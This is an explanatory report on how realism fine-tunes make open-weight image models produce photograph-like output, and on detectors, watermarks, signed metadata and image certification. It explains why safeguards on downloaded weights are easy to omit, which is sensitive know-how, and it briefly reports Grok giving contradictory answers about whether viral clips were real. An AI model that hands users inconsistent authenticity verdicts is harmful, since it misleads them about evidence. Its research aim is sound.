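# Realism fine-tunes of open-weight image models and the detection of synthetic images

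## How open image models work, and three ways to identify their output

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish the weights, the billions of numbers a model acquires in training, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. These are called open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, on new pictures or towards a new objective. Both the extra training and the resulting model are called a fine-tune. A realism fine-tune is meant to make generated images look like ordinary photographs.

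Newsrooms, courts and social platforms sometimes have to decide whether a picture records something that happened. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, report that during a conflict in the Middle East in June 2025, the three most viral AI-generated clips of missile strikes drew over 100 million views. When users asked Grok, the AI assistant on X, whether the clips were authentic, it gave contradictory answers about the same video. Still images pose the same problem, and open weights make it harder because no company can see, log or mark a picture when someone makes it at home.

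### From noise to pixels

Most current open image models are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real images in growing amounts until only noise is left. A neural network, the denoiser, sees images at every stage of this corruption and learns to undo it. After training, it can start from pure noise and gradually turn it into a new image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as moving from coarse structure to fine detail. Generation is slow compared with methods that produce an image in one step, because a large network has to run many times for each image.

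Latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, run the denoiser on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because running it on pixels would be slower. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes how a pretrained autoencoder compresses images into latents, the diffusion process runs on the latents, and the autoencoder's decoder converts the result into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, 48 times fewer numbers than in the original image.

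Suppose a user types "a woman waiting at a bus stop in the rain" into FLUX.2, an open-weight model from the German company Black Forest Labs. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a free software library for image models, describes the parts that then run. A text encoder, itself a language model, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The program draws the starting latent, a block of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. The same random seed, prompt and settings will produce the same picture every time. The denoiser uses the noisy latent and the encoded prompt to compute the direction in which the latent should move. A scheduler, a short piece of ordinary code, moves it a small step that way, and the two repeat this 50 times by default. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

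FLUX.2 uses a version of diffusion known as flow matching, and its mathematics is short. Let x be the latent, c the encoded prompt and t a time that runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished latent). The denoiser v supplies the rate of change:

dx/dt = v(x, t, c)

At each step the scheduler replaces x with x − Δt · v(x, t, c), and over 50 steps Δt averages 0.02. In training, developers mix the latent x₀ of a real image with noise ε to get (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and teach the network to predict ε − x₀, the straight line from image to noise. The resulting paths are nearly straight, which helps keep the number of steps low. Some models need even fewer steps because they are distilled, meaning they are trained to imitate a slower model. The library runs one small FLUX.2 variant in four steps.

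Not every open model fits this outline. *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026), a set of synthetic images for testing detectors, includes images from HunyuanImage-3.0, which handles both text and images in one very large network. The network predicts text one token at a time, as a chatbot does, and uses diffusion only for the image.

In the standard design, the denoiser determines what the picture shows, including its composition, light and texture, and the decoder produces every pixel. A fine-tune that changes only the denoiser still uses the original decoder, so its images contain any traces or marks that the decoder leaves.

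### What a downloader receives, and what a hosted service keeps

A download contains all of these parts as ordinary files. The text encoder on Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-4B* page is 8.05 gigabytes. The generator in the company's newest open image model, from October 2026, needs 11.2 gigabytes at the usual precision and 5.6 at a lower one, according to *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). A further compressed build runs on consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. With that build and the distilled model, an image of about one megapixel takes about four seconds on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card, and under nine on the older RTX 4070.

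The owner of the files can change any of them. Fine-tuners mostly work on the denoiser, either by altering its weights directly or by training a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that the software adds to the base model. Developers encourage this. Black Forest Labs released a base version of its October model specifically for fine-tuning, and common LoRA training tools supported it from the first day.

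The same company also runs hosted services. VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 AI image models* describes the strategy as "open-core," in which paying customers get faster versions on the company's servers and anyone who wants to run a model locally gets open weights. A customer of the hosted service sends a prompt, and perhaps a photograph to edit, to a computer the company controls. The company can read the prompt, refuse it, and inspect and mark the finished image before the customer receives it.

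Black Forest Labs' model card for an earlier release, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, describes which safeguards apply to downloaded copies. On its own servers, the company may filter prompts, uploads and outputs, and its API (the interface through which other software calls the model) adds a signed record of origin to images that customers download. People who download the weights get the filters as separate code, which the company encourages them to use, and an example of a watermark in the program that runs the model. The non-commercial licence for a larger model in the same family requires filters or manual review. These steps are all separate from the weights, so the person who runs the model decides whether they happen. Before release, the company also removed known abuse material from the training data and trained the model to resist requests for sexual images of children or of people who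 have not consented. These precautions carry over to downloaded copies, but they limit what the model will draw and do not make its output recognisable.

Licensed weights are a middle case. Black Forest Labs offers FLUX 3.1 Image through an API and lets companies license FLUX weights to fine-tune and run on their own machines (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 3 December 2026). A licensee gains much of a downloader's freedom, but the developer knows who the licensee is and has a contract with them. "Open-weight" here means only that the public can download the weights, whatever the licence. People in this field use "open source" loosely. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) applies the term to a family whose fast version, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, Qwen distributes under a research licence.

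The main families of open image models as of early December 2026 are listed below. The sizes for FLUX, Qwen-Image and Krea 2 come from Black Forest Labs, which counts the image generator but not the text encoder. The figures for HunyuanImage come from Khan and colleagues, and those for Z-Image come from *Open Source Image Models* (2026), a guide to licences by the vendor invideo.

| Family | Developer | Recent open release | Parameters |
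|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3 Image Klein, October 2026 | 5.6 billion |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | Qwen-Image-2.1, September 2026 | 7 billion |
| Krea 2 | Krea | Krea 2, June 2026 | 12.9 billion |
| Z-Image | Alibaba | Z-Image, on offer by August 2026 | 6 billion |
| HunyuanImage | Tencent | HunyuanImage-3.0, September 2025 | 80 billion, of which 13 billion are active at a time |
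| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, October 2024 | 8 billion |

Older versions remain in circulation because a developer cannot recall files that people have already copied. Most of the research also uses older versions. For example, the realism adapter that Hashmi and colleagues tested in 2026 modifies FLUX.1, which is two generations behind the current FLUX.

### Detectors, content watermarks and signed metadata

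A detector is a classifier that uses only the image itself to label it as synthetic or real. Some detectors look for low-level traces such as odd frequency patterns or the absence of camera-sensor noise. Others feed the image to a large general-purpose vision model and train a small classifier on its output. A third type passes the image through an autoencoder or an older diffusion model and measures how closely the copy matches, because generators tend to reproduce synthetic images more faithfully than real ones. Detectors need no cooperation from the image model's developer or the person who made the picture. They do need training examples, and as Khan and colleagues point out, a detector is only as current as the images it was trained on.

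A content watermark is a hidden signal in each generated image that a matching detector can find. Whoever builds or runs the image model has to add the signal, so the method depends on their cooperation. Checking for it also requires access to the detector. Google widened that access on 7 October 2026, when Kohli (2026) announced a public website that checks files for SynthID, Google's watermark, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. None of the developers in the table above is on that list.

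A positive result from a watermark reader is strong evidence that an image is synthetic. Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" an AI origin. A negative result is weak evidence, because the image may have come from a generator that adds no mark or one whose mark the reader cannot detect. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, stresses that a clean scan cannot prove that a person made the file.

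Signed metadata is a record of an image's origin and edits that travels with the file and has a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The common standard is C2PA. The tool that creates the image must write the record, and every program and website that handles the file must keep it. Many do not, and Hashmi and colleagues note that common processing strips metadata out. This method therefore needs cooperation from more parties than a watermark does. OpenAI runs a public checker for both C2PA records and SynthID marks, but it covers only content from the company's own tools, such as ChatGPT.

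Watermarks and metadata have the same weakness for open-weight models because the user controls the software that would add them. Hashmi and colleagues write that images from open-weight generators carry no such signal. That is slightly overstated, since the FLUX.2 code includes an example watermark, but it is of little help against users who want to deceive, because they can leave it out. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that detection after the fact is the only viable defence against images from these generators.

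### How to read a detector's accuracy

Published detector scores are easy to misread. For example, a website might receive 900 real photographs and 100 synthetic images, and its detector might flag 60 of the synthetic images and, by mistake, 45 of the photographs.

If a detector flags 60 of 100 synthetic images and 45 of 900 real ones, its recall, the share of synthetic images it flags, is 60%. Its false-positive rate, the share of real images it wrongly flags, is 5%. Its plain accuracy, the share of all images it judges correctly (60 synthetic and 855 real), is 91.5%, only slightly above the 90% that a detector would score by never flagging anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for the unequal numbers of real and synthetic images by averaging the accuracy on real images (95%) and on synthetic ones (60%), which gives 77.5%. On this measure, a detector that flags nothing scores 50%, the same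 as chance.

Balanced accuracy can still hide what kind of mistake a detector makes. Hashmi and colleagues ran twenty published detectors on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic images, the latter from generators that the detectors had not seen in training. One of them, FIRE, flagged 998 of the synthetic images and also all 1,000 real ones. Another, UFD, flagged a single synthetic image and 26 real ones. Their balanced accuracies are 49.9% and 48.75%, so by that figure they look alike, although one calls nearly everything fake and the other nearly everything real. (FIRE's score has no natural cut-off, so its result owes something to where the testers drew the line.)

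Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the cut-off above which an image counts as synthetic. A lower cut-off catches more synthetic images but also mislabels more real ones. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate, for instance at 1%, and report the recall at that rate. Hashmi and colleagues use "false positive" in the opposite sense, for a synthetic image that passes as real, because their proposed tool certifies real images.

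The most accurate detector in the test, OmniAID, had a recall of 91.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.2%. At that false-positive rate, a platform that receives a million real photographs a day would wrongly flag 52,000 of them.

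## How fine-tuning makes a model's images look more like photographs

Pictures from image models often have what users call an "AI look". *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports overly smooth skin and an oily sheen on faces in strong models such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.1. Backgrounds also tend to be out of focus. *Boreal*, kudzueye's model card for a realism adapter, says that FLUX.1 tends to produce shallow depth of field and centred poses. Much of this look comes from training models for broad appeal, and realism fine-tunes are meant to undo it.

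The process starts with choosing training images. Developers collect far more pictures than they need, and many rank them with an aesthetic predictor, a small model that estimates how attractive people would find each one. The image-generation company Krea, quoted in the blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), found that LAION Aesthetics, a commonly used predictor, was highly biased towards pictures of women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. An image model trained on pictures selected this way will produce those features by default.

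Lee, Millon and colleagues write in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that automatic filters can reject a picture for motion blur or softness that the photographer intended. For Krea 2 they used quality scores only to drop extremely poor images. They also removed AI-generated pictures from the pretraining data, because even a small proportion biased the model's output.

Later training can make the polished look stronger. Many developers go on to train the model on people's choices between images, and people tend to choose attractive ones. Ye and colleagues point out that a candid snapshot may be highly realistic and still score low because it lacks aesthetic appeal. Krea (2026) describes the usual result as "polished, safe, and nice".

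The medium and large versions of Krea 2 give a hint of how much this later training matters. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large*, a page for customers of its hosting service, describes the large version as having "softer post-training" than the medium one and producing rawer, more textured pictures, with grain and motion blur. The large version is also more than twice the size, so the difference in the pictures may have other causes.

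### Supervised fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter

The simplest remedy for the polished look is to train the model further on pictures that lack it. The fine-tuner gathers and captions these pictures, then continues the original training on them, adjusting the denoiser to reduce its squared error as before. If the new pictures show pores, harsh flash and cluttered rooms, the denoiser gets better at recovering those features from noise. The model uses the same denoiser to generate images, so the features also become more common in its output.

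Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store several extra numbers for each weight it trains. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, a common size in FLUX.1, it contains 9,437,184 weights. In a rank-16 adapter, B has 3,072 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 3,072 columns. Each contains 49,152 weights, so training adjusts 98,304 weights, about 1% as many as W contains.

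For an input h, the adapted layer computes Wh + B(Ah). A reduces the 3,072 numbers in h to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 3,072. The adapter can therefore change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. That can be enough for a consistent shift in style, though it is too few to teach a model everything about photography. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, the user can multiply BA by a strength setting to make the effect weaker or stronger, or add BA permanently to W.

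A home computer can be enough for this kind of training. In 2024, hugovntr published a realism adapter for a fast version of FLUX.1 that took about an hour to train on a machine with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. The training set was more than 1,000 captioned images, all synthetic, so a realism adapter does not strictly need photographs. However, Krea's experience with AI-generated data suggests that an adapter trained this way may pick up the faults of the model that made its training images.

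### What community adapters try to change

The same method can teach a model a drawing style, a product or a real person's face. Realism adapters are a small but steady share of the adapters people make this way. The card for XLabs AI's *flux RealismLora*, an early realism adapter for FLUX.1, shows how to arrange training data (a folder of images with one caption file each) but does not identify the photographs used to train the adapter. The adapter file is 22.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth the size of FLUX.1, whose 12 billion parameters take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each. A hosted copy, XLabs AI's *flux-dev-realism*, has had about a million runs at roughly three cents each, so many people have used the adapter without owning a suitable computer.

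With Boreal, kudzueye wanted fewer blurred backgrounds, more dynamic poses, more realistic skin and busier scenes. The name is short for "Boring Reality", the collection of images behind it, and the sample prompts are for phone photos of people around a table or in a hotel lobby. According to the card, the version with the longest training, 1,000 steps, gives better poses and skin but follows prompts less well and distorts more images. This is a result of overfitting, which means the adapter has learned its small training set too closely. The file is 172 megabytes, still under 1% of the size of the model it modifies.

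In the card, kudzueye also gives a theory of why small adapters work, arguing that the narrow range of photographs FLUX.1 produces "tends to mask how much knowledge the model actually has". On this view, the model already saw plenty of ordinary snapshots in pretraining, and the adapter mainly changes which kind of picture it produces by default. The card doesn't include a test of this theory, but later experiments are relevant to it.

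Newer base models have similar adapters. *HerbstPhoto v4 Flux2*, for FLUX.2, was trained only on its developer's own analogue photographs. The developer made more than 100 training runs, changing one setting at a time. *Krea 2 Realism LoRA*, posted by bonticario, is meant to produce "natural, candid, true-to-life photography" and needs no keywords such as "photorealistic" in the prompt. The page is a copy of another user's card, and the adapter's maker trained it with a commercial online tool. Another Krea 2 adapter, *Inline Skin LoRA*, changes only skin, adding visible pores and fine hair in place of the "airbrushed plastic look" described on its card.

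Krea designed its release with fine-tuning in mind. It published a base version, Krea 2 Raw, which it recommends for fine-tuning, and a faster distilled version, Krea 2 Turbo. bonticario's card follows Krea's advice to train on Raw and generate with Turbo, which gives users the new style at Turbo's speed. By 29 June 2026, in the same month as the open release, a single user had published 1,503 style adapters for Krea 2, 173 of them photographic, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *ilkerzgi Releases Over 1,500 Krea 2 Style LoRAs* (2026).

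These cards are good evidence of what adapter makers want, but they don't reliably show how well the makers succeed, because most use sample images that the maker chose. The skin adapter's card is more careful. It shows images from four random seeds for each of eight kinds of scene, including scenes unlike the training pictures, but readers still have to judge the results by eye.

### Learning from pairs of images

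Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, while preference fine-tuning trains it on judgements of which of two images is better. In the dataset Pick-a-Pic, for example, people saw images made from the same prompt and picked the one they liked. Diffusion-DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains an image model on such pairs. *ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on colourising old photographs, credits Diffusion-DPO with introducing this approach to text-to-image models and improving both their aesthetic scores and their match to the prompt.

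Let w be the image a person chose and l the one they rejected. The program adds noise to both and measures the denoiser's squared error on each, e(w) and e(l). It also measures the errors of a frozen copy of the original model, e₀(w) and e₀(l). For one pair at one noise level, leaving out a weight that depends on the noise level, the loss is:

L = −log σ( −β [ (e(w) − e₀(w)) − (e(l) − e₀(l)) ] )

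The term e(w) − e₀(w) is negative when the model denoises the chosen image better than the frozen copy does. A lower error roughly means that the model is more likely to generate such an image. The term e(l) − e₀(l) measures the same thing for the rejected image, and the minus sign in front of it makes training favour a higher error there. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability the model assigns to the person's choice. Taking −log makes the loss small when that probability is high. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a large β, a small gap between the two images already brings the loss near zero, and training then has little further effect.

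Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 1.00 on both images and β is 100. Before training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the error on the chosen image to 0.98 and raises it on the rejected one to 1.01, the bracket is −0.03 and the loss falls to 0.05. But errors of 1.01 on the chosen image and 1.04 on the rejected one give the same bracket and loss, even though the model has become worse at both.

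Lee and colleagues ran into this problem while training Krea 2. Across different sets of preference data, the model often satisfied the objective by becoming less likely to generate either image in a pair, with the two likelihoods falling at different rates. It drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained visual artefacts appeared. The researchers added a term to the loss to limit the drift.

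Preference data are also limited because people disagree about pictures. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates between annotators of 65.7% and 59.7% for two widely used collections, where guessing would give about 50%. A model trained on such choices learns the preferences that remain after individual tastes cancel out. Krea responded by using fewer, more consistent judges. For the last round of preference training on Krea 2, people inside the company who knew the model's weaknesses made all the annotations.

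### Training with a reward model

Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed collection of choices. The survey *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods offline and contrasts them with online methods, in which the model generates new images during training and receives a score for each. The scores usually come from a reward model, a network trained to predict human choices. PickScore and HPSv2 are common examples. Both turn the image and the prompt into lists of numbers and compute how well the two lists match.

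Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are online methods that work by comparing images within a group. The model generates several images from one prompt, and the reward model scores them. The program then converts each score rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four images score 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30, the mean is 0.25 and their advantages are about −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the last two images more likely, and those that led to the first two less likely. It caps the size of each change, and often adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ordinary flow-matching generation has no randomness after the starting noise, so the program adds some at each step to give the steps probabilities that training can adjust.

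Because the reward model is itself a neural network, other methods, including ReFL and DRaFT, can calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score. They then trace that change back to the denoiser's weights. This needs far less computing; Shen and colleagues used 16 GPU-hours for ReFL and 480 for DanceGRPO. But the calculation becomes unstable over many denoising steps, so these methods train only the late ones, which settle colour and texture.

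All of these methods will exploit errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. They also report that reward models tend to score smooth, low-detail images too highly. Training for a higher score can therefore bring back the look that a realism fine-tune should remove. When Shen and colleagues used PickScore to train only the late steps, their annotators saw more oversmoothed or oversaturated images. In their comparison, DanceGRPO often added gloss and hard bright edges.

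A reward model can also miss obvious faults. Lee and colleagues found that rewarding only beauty and prompt-following led to images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. The general-purpose vision-language models they had used as judges often failed to detect these errors, so the researchers trained a separate model to do so.

### How FLUX.1 Krea and SRPO sought realism

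Krea made FLUX.1 Krea by fine-tuning a base model from Black Forest Labs on carefully selected data. The model was released on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training on Krea's own data. The team found that sets of under a million carefully chosen images worked better than larger, mixed ones, and that public preference data led to symmetrical compositions and soft textures. They therefore trained the model towards a particular taste instead of trying to please everyone.

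Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and reports that it matches FLUX1.1 [pro], a closed model, in human preference tests. The announcement gives no figures. Preference tests also measure how much people like a picture, which may have little to do with how much it looks like a photograph.

Shen and colleagues, mostly at Tencent, tried to get realism out of an ordinary reward model. Their method, SRPO, scores each image twice, once against the prompt with a desired quality such as "realistic" added and once with an unwanted quality added. The reward is the difference. If f is the list of numbers for the image, and C₁ and C₂ are the lists for the two versions of the prompt, then:

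r = f · C₁ − f · C₂ = f · (C₁ − C₂)

If a reward model gives every reddish image a bonus, whatever the prompt, that bonus appears in both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes the bonus and leaves mostly the part that depends on realism. How well the method works depends on how well the reward model recognises the words. Results were weak for "cyberpunk", which is rare in the reward model's training data.

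SRPO also trains the early denoising steps, which shape the whole image. The program adds known noise ε to a finished image x₀, producing the noisy version xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. Because it knows the noise, it can recover the original as x₀ = (xₜ − tε)/(1 − t). The denoiser has to do only a small part of the denoising, and the calculation stays stable even when the image is almost pure noise. Fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev this way took ten minutes on 32 data-centre GPUs.

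To test the result, ten trained annotators and three experts rated images from 500 prompts, with five annotators for each prompt. Every trained model in the comparison used the same reward model, a version of HPSv2.

| Model | Rated "excellent" for realism | HPSv2.1 reward score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, without further training | 8.2% | 0.289 |
| ReFL | 5.5% | 0.298 |
| DRaFT | 8.3% | 0.296 |
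| DanceGRPO | 5.3% | 0.297 |
| SRPO | 38.9% | 0.289 |

The three older methods raised the reward score but left realism unchanged or lower. SRPO left the score unchanged, but almost five times as many of its images earned the top rating for realism. This is the clearest evidence that preference scores and human judgements of realism do not always rise together.

Shen and colleagues evaluated their own method, and only a quarter of the prompts came from the photography category. The realism rating also covered visible artefacts in general, so a clean painting might score well. These weaknesses do not explain a gap of 30 points, but the 38.9% is not the share of images that people took for photographs.

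The experiments lend some support to kudzueye's theory that the base model can already produce ordinary photographs, since SRPO needed no new photographs and very little training. But prompting alone was not enough. When Shen and colleagues added words about realism and lighting to 200 photography prompts, the original FLUX.1-dev still did markedly worse than their fine-tune. They also report that using real photographs in training improved realism further, so the base model still had something to learn.

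### Comparisons with real photographs

RealBench, a test that Ye and colleagues built, compares generated images with photographs. They collected 1,000 real pictures from the internet and free photography sites, wrote captions for them and had each image model generate pictures from the captions. GPT-5, a multimodal model from OpenAI, then compared each generated image with a real one of similar content and picked the more realistic. A score of 50% would mean that it picked the generated image as often as the photograph.

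Ye and colleagues also tested RealGen, their own fine-tune of FLUX.1-dev, which they trained using scores from synthetic-image detectors. In one version, a language model first expands the user's prompt into a fuller description.

| Model | Chosen over a real photograph | HPSv2.1 preference score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.6% | 31.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 training | 19.1% | not given |
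| FLUX.1-dev with PickScore training | 23.0% | not given |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 37.6% | 30.8 |
| SRPO | 40.7% | 29.7 |
| RealGen | 43.4% | 31.9 |
| RealGen with prompt rewriting | 50.2% | 28.2 |

These models all share the FLUX.1 design, so the large differences between them come mainly from fine-tuning and, in the last row, from the prompt. Fine-tuning was enough to raise an open model released in 2024 to the level of the closed models of late 2025. In the same test, Google's Nano Banana scored 42.2% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 33.7%.

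The preference scores in the last column follow a different order. FLUX.1-dev, which lost to the photograph most often, scores higher than FLUX.1 Krea or SRPO, and the version of RealGen that the judge found most realistic, which uses prompt rewriting, scores lowest. A separate measure of how well the image matches the prompt did not fall, so the low score is probably not due to rewriting changing what the picture shows. RealGen without rewriting has the highest preference score and also does well against photographs, so attractiveness and realism are different goals, but one model can sometimes achieve both.

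The effect of ordinary preference training is less clear. In Ye and colleagues' study, GPT-5 chose FLUX.1-dev's images more often after the model was trained on HPSv2.1 or PickScore, whereas the annotators in Shen and colleagues' study saw no gain in realism from training on HPSv2.1. The two studies used different prompts, training runs and questions. The wording of the question alone may matter a great deal. When GPT-5 checked single images for signs of artificiality, HPSv2.1 training lowered the realism score from 43.0 to 39.0. Ye and colleagues observed that both reward models still pushed images towards an artistic or cartoonish style and left skin looking oily.

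A model judge can make thousands of comparisons cheaply and apply the same instructions to every image model. That makes the broad ranking useful, especially the gap between FLUX.1-dev and the realism fine-tunes. Small gaps deserve less weight. Each model took part in at least 3,000 comparisons, some of them against other models. Even if all 3,000 had been against photographs, chance could produce a difference of about 2.5 points between two similar models, and RealGen without rewriting leads SRPO by only 2.7 points. In direct comparisons between open models, FLUX.1 Krea won slightly more often than SRPO (66.4% against 64.3%), although SRPO did better against photographs.

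The absolute percentages are harder to interpret, because the 50.2% reflects GPT-5's choices on this set of pictures. GPT-5 had to choose, so a generated image could win because it looked real, because the photograph looked odd, or because GPT-5 guessed. Pictures on free photography sites are often well lit and carefully composed, and may be easier for an image model to match than a blurred phone snapshot. GPT-5 may also miss faults that people would see, as other vision-language models did with the extra fingers in Krea's training runs.

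There is little human evidence on the same question. Shen and colleagues' annotators, like GPT-5, rated SRPO's images as far more realistic than those of the model it started from. The tests that Black Forest Labs cites for FLUX.1 Krea measure preference. Neither the ratings nor the tests measure how often an ordinary viewer, shown a single image without warning, would take it for a photograph.

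## Four views of what still works once weights are public

Once people have copied a realism fine-tune, its developer cannot recall it or, by default, see what they do with it, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Most people in this debate accept that but disagree about where to act instead. Some would work on detectors for the finished image, and others would certify real photographs, build a mark into the model, or put pressure on the websites that share models.

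### Train detectors on the models people use

Detectors tend to do well on images from the models in their training data and badly on images from other models. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, attribute this to the training data. Most of the collections they review contain many images but from fewer than 20 generators, while thousands of open models are online. Even how a developer resized or compressed an image model's training pictures can affect detection, so a detector may miss one model's images even after training on images from a close relative.

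The proposed remedy is to train a detector on images from many open models. Thousands of fine-tunes on Hugging Face run on the same software library, so a program can download each one and generate a few hundred images from it. Park and Owens sampled 4,763 models this way and added about 40 others by hand. They hope that a detector trained on enough variety will also recognise images from models that were missing from its training data.

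Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENFAKE*, add that a fixed collection soon goes out of date. They built a public platform where people try to make images that fool the current detector. A program checks that each image fits its prompt, and the successful fakes become new training examples. They argue that detection is feasible in real-world conditions with data continually updated in this way. They also argue that watermarks could not replace detection, because watermarks depend on developers' cooperation and have to survive whatever happens to the file afterwards.

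This argument depends on new models having enough in common with old ones for a detector's training to carry over, and on someone continuing to collect the new models. A fine-tune that its maker never uploads contributes no training images, so a detector can catch its output only if it resembles that of other models.

### Certify real images instead

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects large platforms to label AI content well at first and then fall behind as the models improve, according to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*. In a post about the trends he foresaw for 2026, he wrote that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", as Engadget's *Instagram chief* reports. He proposes that camera makers cryptographically sign each image when it is taken.

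*RealSeal* (2024) argues for attaching certificates to real images, in the hope that fakes cannot acquire them, because some generators and editing tools will never add a watermark and people can forge the marks that others add. This argument holds however good detectors become. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes how certification can work. A professional camera writes and signs a C2PA record as it takes the picture, using a key that nobody can extract or clone from its secure hardware. In principle, a generator on a home computer cannot produce that signature.

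Hashmi and colleagues want to certify photographs that have no signature. They note that a generator can reproduce an authentic image exactly, for instance one it memorised in training, and that no examination of the pixels could then tell the photograph from the copy. They also argue that a newsroom does more harm by certifying a fake, which lends it credibility, than by declining to judge, which only leaves the picture unlabelled. They therefore want a tool that certifies images at a known error rate and otherwise abstains. Their version certifies an image only if no known generator can closely reproduce it.

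The test requires the generators' weights, so Hashmi and colleagues have to assume that the most capable generators are public. A private model could produce an image that none of the public ones can reproduce, and the tool might then certify it.

Supporters of certification also worry that real evidence will become less persuasive. *Don't Bring an AI Detector to a Deepfake Fight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a defendant who creates reasonable doubt about a genuine video just by pointing out that deepfakes exist. Hashmi and colleagues cite Huang v. Tesla, in which one side argued that genuine evidence might be AI-generated. A detector would help in such a case only if the court trusted its verdict of "real", and every fake it misses makes that verdict less credible.

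### What the pixels can settle

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a mathematical limit on how well any detector can tell two sources apart. The paper is about text, but the theorem holds for any two sources, so it also limits how well a detector can distinguish camera images from generated ones by their pixels.

The limit depends on the total variation, or TV, between the two sources. Photographs and generated images may pass a yes-or-no test, such as having more than a certain amount of fine noise, with different probabilities. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities that any such test could produce, following the definition in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023). It is 0 if the camera and the generator are equally likely to produce any given image, and 1 if they have no image in common.

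Flagging an image is itself a test of this kind. A detector's recall can therefore exceed its false-positive rate (FPR) by TV at most:

recall ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1)

Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is called the AUROC. This area equals the probability that the detector gives a random synthetic image a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at a recall of TV and climbs to 1 over a width of 1 − TV, then stays at 1 for the remaining width of TV. The area under the climbing part is (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2 and the area under the flat part is TV. Adding them gives the limit:

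AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875. If TV is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.68. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the lowest possible error as ½(1 − TV), so the best possible balanced accuracy is 75% at a TV of 0.5 and 60% at 0.2. Catching 90% of synthetic images at a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

To predict from the theorem that detectors will fail, one must also assume that better generators bring TV close to zero. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* offers some evidence of this for text, since estimated TV fell as the language model GPT-2 grew. The true TV was too hard to estimate, so the researchers first reduced the vocabulary to five symbols. For images, *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a generator matched the distribution of real images exactly,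 no detector could beat always guessing the more common class. It also notes that some detector can do better if the two distributions differ at all.

Existing detectors indicate how far away that point is, because the same inequality means that TV is at least as large as any detector's recall minus its false-positive rate. In Hashmi and colleagues' test, OmniAID's recall of 91.7% and false-positive rate of 5.2% imply a TV of at least about 0.87. The synthetic images in that test were therefore far from indistinguishable from the real ones, although some of the gap may come from differences in subject matter or file processing.

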